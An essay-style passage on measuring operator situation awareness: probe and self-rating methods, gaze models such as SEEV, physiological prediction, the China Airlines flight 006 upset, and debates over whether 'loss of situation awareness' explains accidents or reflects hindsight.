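It is much easier to ask operators how aware they were. The most common method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which they rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. SART doesn't require a task analysis or pausing the task. But most of the studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART scores and scores from either SAGAT or SPAM.

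Part of the explanation is that people can't report gaps they haven't noticed. The drone supervisor thinks every drone is on course, so she has no reason to lower her rating because of drone 3. Also, two of SART's three subjects, attention and demand, are closer to workload than to knowledge. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when a task has gone well, whatever they knew at the time. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers to probes but got fewer of them right.

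Self-ratings also differ from other people's ratings. In Garland and Endsley, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag report on 238 F-15 pilots who rated themselves and each other. Supervisors' and fellow pilots' ratings correlated at about 0.9, but self-ratings correlated with the others' ratings at only 0.45 to 0.57. The ratings were about how good each pilot generally was at maintaining awareness, so they measure something closer to a talent than to knowledge on a particular flight. Bell and Waag chose ratings over SAGAT because they wanted a measure that squadrons could use during ordinary training, including in real aircraft.

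## Measuring the process and comparing it with the state

A wrong answer to a probe reveals a gap in the operator's knowledge but not how it arose. To explain the gap, a researcher needs to record situation assessment as it happens.

To measure situation assessment, researchers most often record gaze. An eye tracker shows where an operator looks, in what order and for how long, without interrupting the task, but it doesn't record what the operator hears or already remembers. An experimenter can also hide information until the operator asks for it, so that each request shows what the operator wanted to know. But this makes information harder to get than usual, and people may ask for less of it. Operators can think aloud as they work, which partly shows how they interpret what they see, but few people can do this while landing an aircraft. Crews already talk to each other as they work, and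 recordings capture their questions, corrections and warnings. Silence is harder to interpret, because crew members may have stopped sharing information or may all have it already.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* groups gaze with heart rate and brain activity as physiological measures. Of these, only gaze is clearly a process measure, because people find things out by looking.

### The proposals of 1992

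In their 1992 report for NASA, Tenney and colleagues suggested measuring awareness with scenarios that strain a pilot's attention, for example through misleading indicators or interruptions. They also proposed tasks for these scenarios, including category judgements and information seeking. Some of these ideas test the process and others test the state.

A misleading indicator mainly tests the process. Suppose a faulty gauge shows that a fuel tank is full. A pilot who assesses the situation well should notice that the gauge disagrees with the fuel flow and the time in the air, and a researcher can record whether and when the pilot makes this comparison. The pilot's belief about the fuel at the end of the flight is part of the state, and a probe question could measure it.

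Interrupting a pilot partway through a checklist can test both the process of situation assessment, by whether she returns to the checklist, and the state of situation awareness, by whether she knows which items remain.

In a category judgement, the pilot says what kind of thing she is dealing with, such as a failing engine or a failing sensor. This measures the state, much as a Level 2 probe does. If the researcher repeats the question as evidence comes in, the time the pilot takes to change her mind also gives some information about the process.

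Information seeking is the most direct measure of the process. It also hints at the state because, according to perceptual cycle theory, a pilot's schema directs her search. A pilot who asks for the fuel flow after losing thrust probably suspects a problem with the fuel supply, although she may only be following a checklist.

To tell from any of these records whether a pilot searched well, a researcher needs to compare it with a standard for a good search.

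### How often to look

John Senders, who studied how people monitor instruments, proposed a standard in 1964. It depends on an instrument's bandwidth, $W$, which is the highest frequency at which its reading fluctuates. By a theorem from communications engineering, anyone who wants to reconstruct a fluctuating signal from separate readings has to take at least two readings per cycle of its fastest fluctuation:

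$$\text{looks per second} \geq 2W$$

A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles per second takes 20 seconds to complete its fastest fluctuation, so someone monitoring it must look at it once every 10 seconds. If the person can also see how fast the pointer is moving, each look provides more information, and one every 20 seconds is enough.

Senders tested the rule by having people watch dials whose pointers moved at random and press a key when one crossed a limit. With five students and four dials, he found that they looked at each dial about $0.05 + 2.44W$ times a second, which is close to the rule. In later experiments with six dials and five high school students, the line was much flatter, at $0.18 + 0.61W$. For three of those six dials, this gives:

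| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per minute the rule requires | Looks required if the watcher also reads speed | Looks per minute on Senders's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.12 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.48 | 57.6 | 28.8 | 28.4 |

The students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as they needed to, perhaps because they forgot its reading between looks. They looked at the fastest dial only half as often as the basic rule requires, but almost exactly as often as they needed to if they were also reading the pointer's speed. So whether they watched the fastest dial often enough depends on what they took in at each look, which an eye tracker can't record.

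The rule also assumes that the watcher wants to follow every movement. Someone who only has to catch a pointer crossing a limit can ignore it while it is far from the limit and look back sooner when it is close. When 86 students later repeated the six-dial task, where they looked depended on what the pointers were doing as well as on the pointers' bandwidths.

Above all, the rule treats all instruments as equally important. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the gaze of 40 pilots during landings and took the number of looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose readings changed fastest. Fitts's team hadn't recorded the readings, so nobody could check whether Moray was right.

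### Where to look

Wickens and colleagues built importance into a model called SEEV, which predicts how people divide their gaze between areas such as a display panel or a window. Its name comes from four factors:

- Salience is how strongly something in the area attracts attention, for instance by flashing.
- Effort is how hard it is to look there, for instance because it requires turning the head.
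- Expectancy is how often the person expects new information there, which is similar to Senders's bandwidth.
- Value is how much the information matters to the task.

In a simple version of the model, each area $i$ gets a score, and its share of gaze is its score divided by the total for all areas:

$$A_i = sS_i - fF_i + eE_i + vV_i \qquad\qquad p_i = \frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}$$

$S$, $F$, $E$ and $V$ stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the lowercase letters are their weights. Setting $s$ and $f$ to zero makes the formula a standard for where people should look rather than a prediction of where they will look, because only expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere.

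For example, the supervisor of the six drones might have a map, a battery panel on a side screen and a message log that flashes. With every weight that isn't zero set to 1, the model gives:

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Ideal share | Salience | Effort | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Battery panel | 1 | 3 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 17% |
| Message log | 1 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 0 | 33% |

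The battery panel should get twice as much of her gaze as the message log, but the model predicts the reverse. A designer could correct this by stopping the flashing and moving the battery panel to the main screen.

Researchers usually score a person by the model fit, which is the correlation between the ideal shares and the actual ones. Suppose the supervisor spends 55 per cent of her time on the map, 20 per cent on the batteries and 25 per cent on the messages. Her fit is 0.79, which sounds good, although she looks at the messages more than at the batteries. When there are only a few areas and one takes most of the gaze, almost anyone who looks mainly at that area will get a high score.

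### A test in a simulated operation

*The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who fit the model better also know more. Sixty-one anaesthetists, 30 junior and 31 senior, wore eye trackers while they anaesthetised a simulated patient. Three experts set the expectancy and value of each area, and the researchers left out salience and effort so that the model would describe where people should ideally look.

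The critical phase was intubation, when the anaesthetist inserts a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe. During this phase, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute and the anaesthetic machine gave an alarm. Most runs also included events with no immediate bearing on the patient's safety, such as an operating light going off. The researchers then stopped the scenario, led the anaesthetist out of the room and asked 13 questions. The answers about heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and the alarm gave a Level 1 score.

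On average, the anaesthetists divided their gaze much as the model prescribed, with a correlation of 0.78 across the five phases of the procedure. Those whose gaze fitted the model better during intubation had slightly higher Level 1 scores (a correlation of 0.255). Fit over the whole procedure didn't correlate significantly with Level 1 scores, but it correlated at 0.293 with a broader score that included events in the room. An expert who read all the answers judged that 16 of the 61 anaesthetists had good awareness of the patient overall, but their gaze didn't fit the model significantly better than that of the rest.

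Grundgeiger and colleagues conclude that model fit can serve as a process measure for Level 1, though they want confirmation from more sensitive tests of awareness. The evidence is weak, because only two of the six correlations they calculated between fit and knowledge were significant, and those two only just reached the usual threshold. The share of gaze on the monitoring equipment during intubation, which can be calculated without a model, correlated just as strongly with Level 1 scores (0.257).

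The test may also have been too insensitive to show a stronger relationship. The anaesthetists spent over 90 per cent of the intubation looking at the patient, so their fits varied little, from 0.80 to 0.89, which made any relationship with knowledge harder to detect. They answered only one set of questions, and they could get some of the answers without looking, by hearing the alarm and the slowing heartbeat.

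The relationship with events in the room is easier to explain. Anaesthetists who looked more at the patient noticed fewer of these events, and those who looked more at things outside the model, such as the walls and the nurse's face, noticed more. Looking at these things was wasted time by the model's standard, but it helped the anaesthetists answer some of the questions. A process measure and a set of probes can be expected to agree only if they are based on the same judgement of what matters.

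### How often gaze and probes agree

*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises a review of studies that compared eye tracking with another measure of awareness in the same people. Four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure, as did three of the five that used SART ratings.

The words "at least one" matter because an eye tracker produces many measures, including the number and length of fixations and the time spent on each area. A researcher who tests five unrelated measures has about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck. But most of these studies were small. According to Grundgeiger and colleagues, earlier studies of working professionals had between 11 and 29 participants. In one of them, clinicians who spent more time looking at the monitor during a simulated resuscitation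 of a newborn tended to have higher SAGAT scores. The correlation of 0.39 was larger than any between fit and knowledge in the intubation study, but it wasn't significant.

Where gaze and the direct measures gave different results, gaze tended to predict performance better. This might be a problem for defining situation awareness as knowledge, since knowledge is supposed to guide action. But gaze may predict performance better for reasons that have little to do with awareness. In many laboratory tasks, performance depends mostly on looking at the right thing. Gaze also varies with workload and emotion, which can affect performance in other ways.

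### Scoring eye movements against the task

De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) make the strongest claims for gaze in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*. They argue that researchers should check at each moment whether an operator is looking at what the task requires. Counting eye movements is not enough, because a driver who looks around a lot may be well aware at a busy junction but distracted on an empty road.

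Besides the familiar complaints about memory and interruption, de Winter and colleagues object that freeze probes measure only what people can report. A practised driver changes gear without thinking about it and may process other information in the same way. They cite three replies Mica Endsley made in 1995: people can retrieve such information from long-term memory, multiple-choice questions make this easier, and people who expect questions remember more. The last reply also raises a problem, since people who memorise things for the test may know more than they would at work.

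They also cite a planning experiment in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or by data link. SAGAT scores fell as the technology got richer, apparently because people had less to remember. A designer who relied on these scores would have chosen voice alone. As with call signs and speed bugs, that choice would be a mistake only if the teams could safely rely on the technology for the information.

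For their own evidence, de Winter and colleagues used the 86 students who repeated Senders's task. Each student watched six dials in seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its limit. After each video the screen went blank, and the student drew where the pointers had been. The researchers calculated three scores:

- The performance score was the percentage of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second.
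- The gaze score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second.
- The freeze-probe score was the percentage of dials for which the student drew the pointer on the correct side of the limit.

Performance correlated more strongly with the gaze score (0.78) than with the freeze-probe score (0.20). De Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements measure awareness more effectively than SAGAT, the freeze-probe method.

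However, the comparison gives gaze an advantage, because the gaze and performance scores concern the same crossings within the same one-second windows, and a student could hardly see a pointer cross its limit without looking at or near it. De Winter and colleagues make a similar complaint about a driving study in which SAGAT scores predicted how well people anticipated hazards, arguing that the two tests measured nearly the same thing. Students who were simply trying harder would also have looked and pressed more. For single crossings, the correlation between looking and pressing was 0.31.

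The freeze probes were unlikely to work well, because the pointers moved at random and the students had no reason to remember them once the video ended. The students scored 57.7 per cent on average, when guessing would have given 50. Each student's score came from 42 answers, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 8.6. Nearly four-fifths of the variance between students could have been due to chance, and scores with that much chance variation can't correlate strongly with any other measure.

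De Winter and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They accept that students might remember more in a meaningful task, and that researchers have not yet shown that gaze predicts later performance rather than performance at the same moment. They also recognise that people can look at something without taking it in, as drivers sometimes do before a crash.

Defenders of probes can add that gaze covers only Level 1. The drone supervisor could look at every battery reading at the right time and still not realise that drone 1 would run out first. De Winter and colleagues reply in part that someone who understands a situation will look at the things that signal trouble ahead, such as the turned front wheels of a parked car. That makes gaze a clue to understanding, but a driver might also look at the car for an unrelated reason, such as its red colour.

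Both methods need someone to decide in advance what matters, as de Winter and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring gaze has a clear advantage outside simulators and provides a continuous record.

### Predicting the answers from the body

Researchers can also try to predict probe answers from physiological signals. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including an eye tracker, scalp electrodes and a heart monitor. For 24 minutes the participants ran a simplified cockpit in which they monitored gauges and an autopilot, answered radio calls and managed fuel. The simulation froze 12 times, and at each freeze they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness.

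Smith and colleagues then built models to estimate these scores from the sensor data and tested them on data they hadn't used to build them. They measured accuracy with $Q^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It was 0.14 for Level 1, 0.00 for Level 2, 0.26 for Level 3 and 0.36 for the total. The models did better at every level than models built on shuffled scores, but for Level 2 (comprehension) they were no better than guessing the average.

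Projection was easier to predict than perception, which is surprising because gaze is supposed to reveal perception (Level 1). The sensors may have been partly detecting workload. Some trials had twice as many primary events as others, and a busy participant may have both different brain activity and less time to think ahead. The models could then use signs of workload to predict who would answer badly, without detecting what participants knew.

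Smith and colleagues treat the freeze-probe answers as the truth. This is reasonable if the aim is to replace probes where they can't be used, but it means the study can't show whether the sensors or the probes measure awareness better. If the sensors picked up real awareness that the probes missed, they would count it as an error in their analysis. De Winter's team used performance as the criterion instead, and so reached a more favourable view of gaze. Neither criterion is neutral, because Mica Endsley's theory separates awareness from performance, and de Winter's team doubts that probe answers reveal all that people know.

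### Poor instruments or different things

When gaze and probes disagree, one explanation is that at least one of them is a poor instrument. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{gaze}} \times R_{\text{probe}}}$$

Each $R$ is a measure's reliability, the proportion of its variance that isn't random error. Suppose the true correlation between good visual scanning and knowledge is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the gaze measure and 0.4 for the probes. The observed correlation would be about 0.32, and a study of 20 people would find it significant a little more than a quarter of the time. It would then be unsurprising for four in ten studies to succeed, especially as some tried several eye-tracking measures. The true reliabilities are largely unknown. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no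 reliabilities reported for eye tracking in the reviews it covers, and few for SAGAT.

The other explanation is that both instruments work and measure different things. This fits Endsley's separation of the state from the process, since people can reach the same knowledge in different ways. On her view, a perfect gaze measure and a perfect set of probes would still not correlate perfectly, so a modest correlation does not count against either. It is more of a problem for Dominguez's definition, which covers both the search for information and the resulting mental picture.

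Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking more questions and recording more looks. If the correlation is weak because the instruments are poor, it should rise as the measures become more reliable. If the process and the state really differ, it should level off well below 1. Researchers could also try to change one without the other. A good briefing just before a freeze should raise probe scores with little change in where people look. A display that is easy to find but hard to interpret should lower scores even when people look at it just as often.

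In the intubation study, the measures of process and state disagreed in a way that better instruments probably wouldn't fix. The anaesthetists fitted the model well during intubation, with an average of 0.82, yet only 13 of the 61 noticed the fall in heart rate. They were looking at the patient's airway, as the experts thought they should, and the monitor showing the heart rate got less than 1 per cent of their gaze. Training them to look at the monitor more often would mean looking away from the airway at a critical moment. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest making important changes more conspicuous or having other staff help, so that the anaesthetist can learn about the heart rate without looking for it.

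## What counts as a failure

Whether the anaesthetists who missed the falling heart rate had failed depends on whether the standard is what they did or what they knew. Applying both standards to someone who watches a storage tank gives four cases:

| | Accurate knowledge | Inaccurate knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process | She checks the level regularly and knows what it is | She checks the level regularly, but a faulty sensor misleads her |
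| Unsound process | He hasn't checked for hours, but the level hasn't changed | He hasn't checked for hours, and the level has risen |

A process is sound here if it would usually give the operator an accurate picture when the equipment works as she has good reason to expect. An operator can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so the table applies to one fact at a time.

The definitions differ on whether an operator has failed when they look carefully but misunderstand the situation, or understand it correctly without looking. Nobody disputes that an operator who looks carefully and understands the situation has succeeded, or that one who does neither has failed.

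### Ruth and Colin

Ruth is in charge of a chemical tank while it fills. Every ten minutes she reads the level on two displays, compares them and writes the figure down, as the plant's procedures require. Both displays show 70 per cent, but the tank is 95 per cent full. The displays are wrong because they both depend on the same float, which has jammed for the first time since the plant opened.

Colin looks after a similar tank somewhere else. He read the level as 60 per cent when his shift began and has been watching football on his phone ever since. Lorries usually come to fill or empty the tank a couple of times a shift, but tonight the first one has broken down, so the level is still 60 per cent. If an experimenter asked him for the level, he would get full marks.

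Many philosophers would say that Colin doesn't know the level. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. The man's belief about the time is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Since Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge, she could say that Colin lacks it. But her method, SAGAT, scores only whether an answer is correct, and she encourages participants to guess. In practice she measures accurate belief, so Colin would count as having situation awareness.

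He wouldn't keep passing. Suppose the lorries come at random, $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and that each visit makes the old reading wrong for good. Someone who looks every $T$ hours is then right for this share of the time:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

With one lorry every four hours, an operator who looks once in an eight-hour shift is right 43 per cent of the time, and one who looks every ten minutes is right 98 per cent. A single question at a random moment would therefore fail to catch Colin, who looks once a shift, nearly half the time. If he were asked on four different nights, he would have less than a 4 per cent chance of being right on all of them. Asking Ruth again wouldn't help in the same way, because she would be wrong every time until someone repaired the float, however well she did her job.

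### What the definitions imply

By Endsley's definition, Ruth lacks awareness of the level, although her situation assessment is sound. She needs a second, independent sensor. Colin is aware of the level for now, but his assessment is faulty. He needs closer supervision, or an alarm that makes constant checking unnecessary. A manager who measured only what the two of them knew tonight would repair Ruth's equipment but do nothing about Colin's poor assessment.

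Companion and colleagues define awareness as a skilled activity, so by their definition Ruth has situation awareness and Colin doesn't, which reverses both verdicts. This seems fairer to them as workers, but it could mislead the manager in a different way, because training everyone to behave like Ruth would leave the float jammed. Smith and Hancock would agree about Colin, who isn't pursuing the task. They would probably agree about Ruth too, if the plant's procedures are the arbiter.

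Sarter and Woods's definition requires a comprehensive and coherent picture that the operator keeps updating. Colin doesn't meet it because he isn't updating anything. Ruth seems to meet it, since her picture is coherent and the definition doesn't mention accuracy. Sarter and Woods presumably took accuracy for granted, though.

Adams, Tenney and Pew would say that Ruth had a good process and a bad product, and that Colin had the opposite. Dominguez would agree. This describes both cases correctly, but it leaves "did she have situation awareness?" without a single answer. Stanton and colleagues would ask about the plant instead. Nothing in Ruth's control room showed the true level, so the system lacked awareness whatever she did, whereas Colin's gauge showed it and he never looked. Lundberg would describe what each operator knew and did together with the equipment they were using, which in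 Ruth's case draws attention to the float.

### China Airlines flight 006

Operators rarely stay in one cell of the table for long. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the others after a routine throttle change, and it went out about 90 seconds later. The remaining engines then turned the aircraft to the right.

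A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder and could only turn the control wheel to the left, by at most about 23 degrees. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the following times and angles from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left | Left the autopilot on |
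| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, its limit | About 3° left | Left the autopilot on |
| 10:13:58 | At its limit | Level | Left the autopilot on |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | Had just released the altitude hold in order to descend |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right | Disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster |

The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

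Until about 10:14, the instruments the captain normally scanned gave him little reason to worry about the bank. His attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's bank and pitch against an artificial horizon, was close to level, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, which he was watching closely, the only sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel. He wasn't holding the wheel, and the NTSB found that it wasn't part of his regular scan, so as far as looking is concerned, he was like Ruth.

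The resemblance is imperfect, because he had the background knowledge to work out what he couldn't easily see. His training manual told him to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure, and he had handled such failures on 11 simulator flights. The NTSB thought a captain with his experience should have known that the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. He had the Level 1 facts about the engine and the airspeed but didn't understand what they meant for control of the aircraft.

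Over the next 50 seconds, both the captain's assessment of the situation and his knowledge of it were poor. The bank grew from zero to 64 degrees, and an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator showed it. The NTSB concluded that his eyes had become fixed on the airspeed. This conclusion rests on his own statement and his actions, since nobody recorded his gaze and the cockpit voice recorder had taped over the relevant half hour. It is still convincing, because a captain who knew his aircraft was banking at 60 degrees would hardly have disconnected the autopilot just to lower the nose faster.

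What happened next is harder to classify. The captain did look at his attitude indicator, and saw the horizon line turn until it was vertical. He checked the first officer's indicator and the standby, and both matched his own. The crew nevertheless believed that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and thought the pilots had become spatially disoriented, meaning they had lost their sense of which way was up. A pilot should compare the three instruments, and three that agree are probably right. The captain's situation assessment was unsound if the process includes interpreting information. If it includes only gathering information, his assessment was sound at this point, and his knowledge was still wrong even though no sensor was faulty.

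The flight engineer also formed a false belief. The three good engines were at idle, so their gauges looked much like those of the dead one, and he concluded that all four had gone out. He could have realized they had not, because the aircraft still had electrical power. But he switched on the standby ignition, as the checklist for a multiple engine failure required, so his response was correct for the situation he thought he was in.

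The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. These findings describe a process, and they suggest telling pilots to scan better and take manual control sooner, which this captain's training had already covered. The NTSB made no formal recommendations in its report, but it urged the aviation authority to finish developing a training programme in crew coordination.

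Asking what the captain needed to know, and when, suggests a different remedy. The autopilot reached its limit 67 seconds before he disconnected it, while the aircraft was still almost level. A warning at that moment would have alerted him that the autopilot had reached its limit, which his usual scan couldn't reveal. The process description doesn't rule out such a warning, but it focuses on where the captain was looking, whereas a list of what he didn't know leads more naturally to cockpit design.

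### Jones and Endsley's classification

Debra Jones and Endsley tried to find out how often different failures occur. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), they classified 262 errors in 143 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers voluntarily report things that went wrong. They assigned 76.3 per cent of the errors to Level 1, 20.3 per cent to Level 2 and 3.4 per cent to Level 3:

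| Level | Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information not available | 13.0% |
| 1 | Information hard to detect or distinguish | 11.1% |
| 1 | Failure to monitor or observe information | 35.1% |
| 1 | Misperception | 8.7% |
| 1 | Memory loss | 8.4% |
| 2 | All categories, such as using the wrong mental model | 20.3% |
| 3 | All categories, such as assuming that a trend will continue | 3.4% |

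The levels are supposed to be levels of knowledge, but most of the categories under them aren't kinds of knowledge or ignorance. Failing to monitor concerns what a person does or doesn't do. Forgetting is also part of a process, and Endsley adds in a 2000 chapter that it often occurred alongside distractions and interruptions. The two categories at the top of the table describe the equipment or the surroundings. Ruth and an operator who never looked would both have a Level 1 error, for opposite reasons.

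Endsley can defend the arrangement. Doctors classify some diseases by the organ affected and then by the cause, as with viral hepatitis. In the same way, the level identifies what the pilot didn't know, and the category explains why. On this reading, the classification uses her distinction between state and process instead of violating it. It is also more useful than either half alone, since an airline couldn't tell from the levels alone whether to buy new displays or retrain its crews.

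The 3.4 per cent share for projection errors doesn't show that pilots are good at projection. A pilot who hasn't noticed a mountain will also fail to understand the danger and to foresee the collision. If a researcher classifies each chain by the first thing that went wrong, most errors will count as Level 1, even if better projection would have saved many of the flights. People can also report only the errors they eventually discover. A pilot who finds himself at the wrong altitude knows that he missed something, but one who failed to anticipate a conflict that never developed has nothing to report.

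Another difficulty is that not monitoring something counts as a failure only if the pilot should have been monitoring it. In the largest category, the information was available but the pilot didn't attend to it. Pilots always leave much of the available information unattended, so somebody has to decide which omissions were errors.

### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Jones and Endsley say what kind of loss occurred, whereas accident investigators have often said only that a crew "lost situation awareness". Safety researcher Dekker (2015) reports in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that 85 per cent of the reports produced by Australia's transport safety bureau in 1996 referred to such a loss. A description that fits so many accidents does little to distinguish one from another. The late safety expert Trevor Kletz, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation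 awareness: Making sense of the world*, similarly said that blaming accidents on "human error" is about as useful as blaming falls on gravity.

Flach warned in 1995 that such explanations risk presenting situation awareness as the cause of itself, and Billings made the same complaint. Flach called situation awareness a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a causal explanation, but he thought that as a description it could prompt research into how a system's design affects performance. Dekker describes a version of the circular argument in which the crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent. Investigators infer the complacency from the loss of situation awareness, so citing complacency adds no evidence.

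The investigators of flight 006 could avoid circular reasoning because they had the captain's statement and the record of his actions as well as the outcome. They could say that he didn't know how steeply the aircraft was banking and so was unprepared to correct it when he disconnected the autopilot. They would have had to abandon that explanation if he had told the first officer a few seconds earlier that they were banking at 50 degrees. The circularity objection therefore applies to careless use of the state definition, and equally to careless use of "failure to monitor".

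Dekker and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel made a broader charge in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argue that human factors is prone to folk models, commonsense explanations that pass for scientific ones. Such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure. They are hard to falsify, and people apply them to situations they weren't meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel's worked example is complacency about automation, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?*, note that the two put lack of situation awareness in the same class.

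Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness along with mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of empirical studies and argued that researchers can measure all three and distinguish them from performance. Researchers can also check situation awareness against a ground truth by comparing what an operator believes with the actual state of the world.

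The argument about ground truth is the strongest of these, because it shows that a claim about what a particular operator knew can be falsified. The size of the literature matters less, because researchers will produce studies of any construct that enough of them agree to measure. Endsley also breaks the construct into parts, which Dekker and Hollnagel say folk models don't do. A task analysis divides "situation awareness" into dozens of separate questions, and a researcher who reports the answers one by one is doing more than substituting a label.

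The general claim that good awareness makes good performance more likely is harder to falsify. If an operator does well without good awareness, a defender can credit luck or the automation, and if an aware operator does badly, the defender can blame the decision. Only a large set of cases could refute the claim. The meta-analysis of 87 studies could have found no association between awareness and performance, but it found a moderate one. Researchers also sometimes conclude that awareness wasn't the problem. Endsley's 2000 chapter cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6 per cent involved a poor decision by a crew who seemed to have adequate awareness.

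Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers should pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. For flight 006, this would mean recording that the captain applied no rudder before losing control and left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Those facts are more certain than any claim about his awareness, but they would be the same whether he didn't know that the aircraft was rolling or knew and trusted the autopilot to correct it. A display that made the roll more obvious would help only in the first case. Someone who wants to prevent the next accident therefore has to guess what the captain was thinking, and it is better to state that guess explicitly.

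### Hindsight

Dekker also objects that an investigator can always find something the operator didn't know, because no one can know everything about a situation. After an accident, the investigator knows which few facts mattered and calls the operator's ignorance of them a loss of situation awareness. In Dekker's view, the phrase then means only that the investigator knows more now than the operator did at the time.

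Whether this is right depends on how the investigator decides what the operator should have known. Let $K$ be the facts that the operator knew. Let $R$ be the facts that anyone in the job must know, according to a task analysis done beforehand, and let $H$ be the facts that turned out to matter. Only $H$ depends on the outcome. Dekker describes an investigator who reports $H \setminus K$, the facts that mattered and that the operator didn't know. A researcher who follows Endsley's method reports $R \setminus K$, the required facts that the operator didn't know.

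The aircraft's bank at 10:14:45 belongs to both $R$ and $H$, because every pilot must know roughly how far the aircraft is banking, whether or not an accident follows. Saying that the captain lacked this knowledge therefore doesn't rely on hindsight. The position of the control wheel clearly belongs to $H$, but probably nobody would have put it in $R$ before the accident, because it lay outside the captain's normal scan. An investigator who criticised him for not knowing it would be open to Dekker's objection.

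Task analysts can't escape hindsight entirely. The experienced people they interview learned what matters partly from earlier accidents, and after this one they might well add the control wheel to the list. This is a good way to improve the list, as long as nobody uses the new version to judge the captain whose accident prompted it. Pew's standard of what a crew could have obtained also protects against hindsight. Ruth's list certainly includes the level of the tank, so she lacked required knowledge, but she had no reasonable way of getting it.

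Ruth's case also shows why the state definition doesn't imply that someone who lacks awareness is to blame. Endsley made this point in reply to Dekker. Carsten and Vanderhaegen, who introduced the debate, report her as arguing that the construct is valid and helps diagnose how designers should improve a system. Her figures with Jones support her, since in nearly a quarter of the errors the information was missing or hard to detect. Endsley seems right about the definition, but Dekker is objecting to how investigators and prosecutors use the phrase to assign blame. He seems right that they often do this, and a correct account of what the phrase implies won't necessarily stop them.

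Dekker also makes a more philosophical objection, that the construct treats the mind as an imperfect mirror of the world. This would count against the definition itself if the definition needed that theory, but it doesn't. The crew of flight 006 thought that their attitude indicators had failed when the indicators were working. To say that the crew were mistaken is to compare their belief with a fact, which doesn't require any particular theory of the mind.

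### Whether a process definition escapes hindsight

Judging operators by what they did might seem fairer, since they control where they look but not whether a float jams, and investigators often judge them this way. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, cite an NTSB study of 37 airline accidents involving crew error, which found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of them. They also cite an international review of 24 accidents in which crews flew into the ground. In half of these, the crew "did not monitor properly".

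"Inadequate" and "properly" are as open to hindsight as "loss of situation awareness" is. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common pattern in which investigators show afterwards that the data a pilot needed were available and then conclude that the pilot was the cause. An investigator who knows about the jammed float can argue in the same way that Ruth's process was perhaps unsound, because she could have worked out the level from how long the pump had been running. Before the float jammed, nobody would have called her careless for not doing that calculation.

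The 84 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often crews monitor badly on flights that end safely. If a similar lapse occurs on 5 per cent of those flights, the odds of an accident are about a hundred times higher with a lapse than without one. If it occurs on 80 per cent of them, the odds are only about a third higher. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research on cockpit controls and displays which found that pilots misread instruments without crashing, often because they caught the mistake in time. A misreading usually led to disaster only in combination with something else.

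A process standard is less vulnerable to hindsight if someone sets it in advance, and so is a list of required knowledge. The instructions in the captain's manual to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot existed long before the flight, so we can say without hindsight that he didn't follow them. The important distinction is therefore between standards that people set before the event and standards that they construct after it. Both kinds can be used with a state definition or a process definition.

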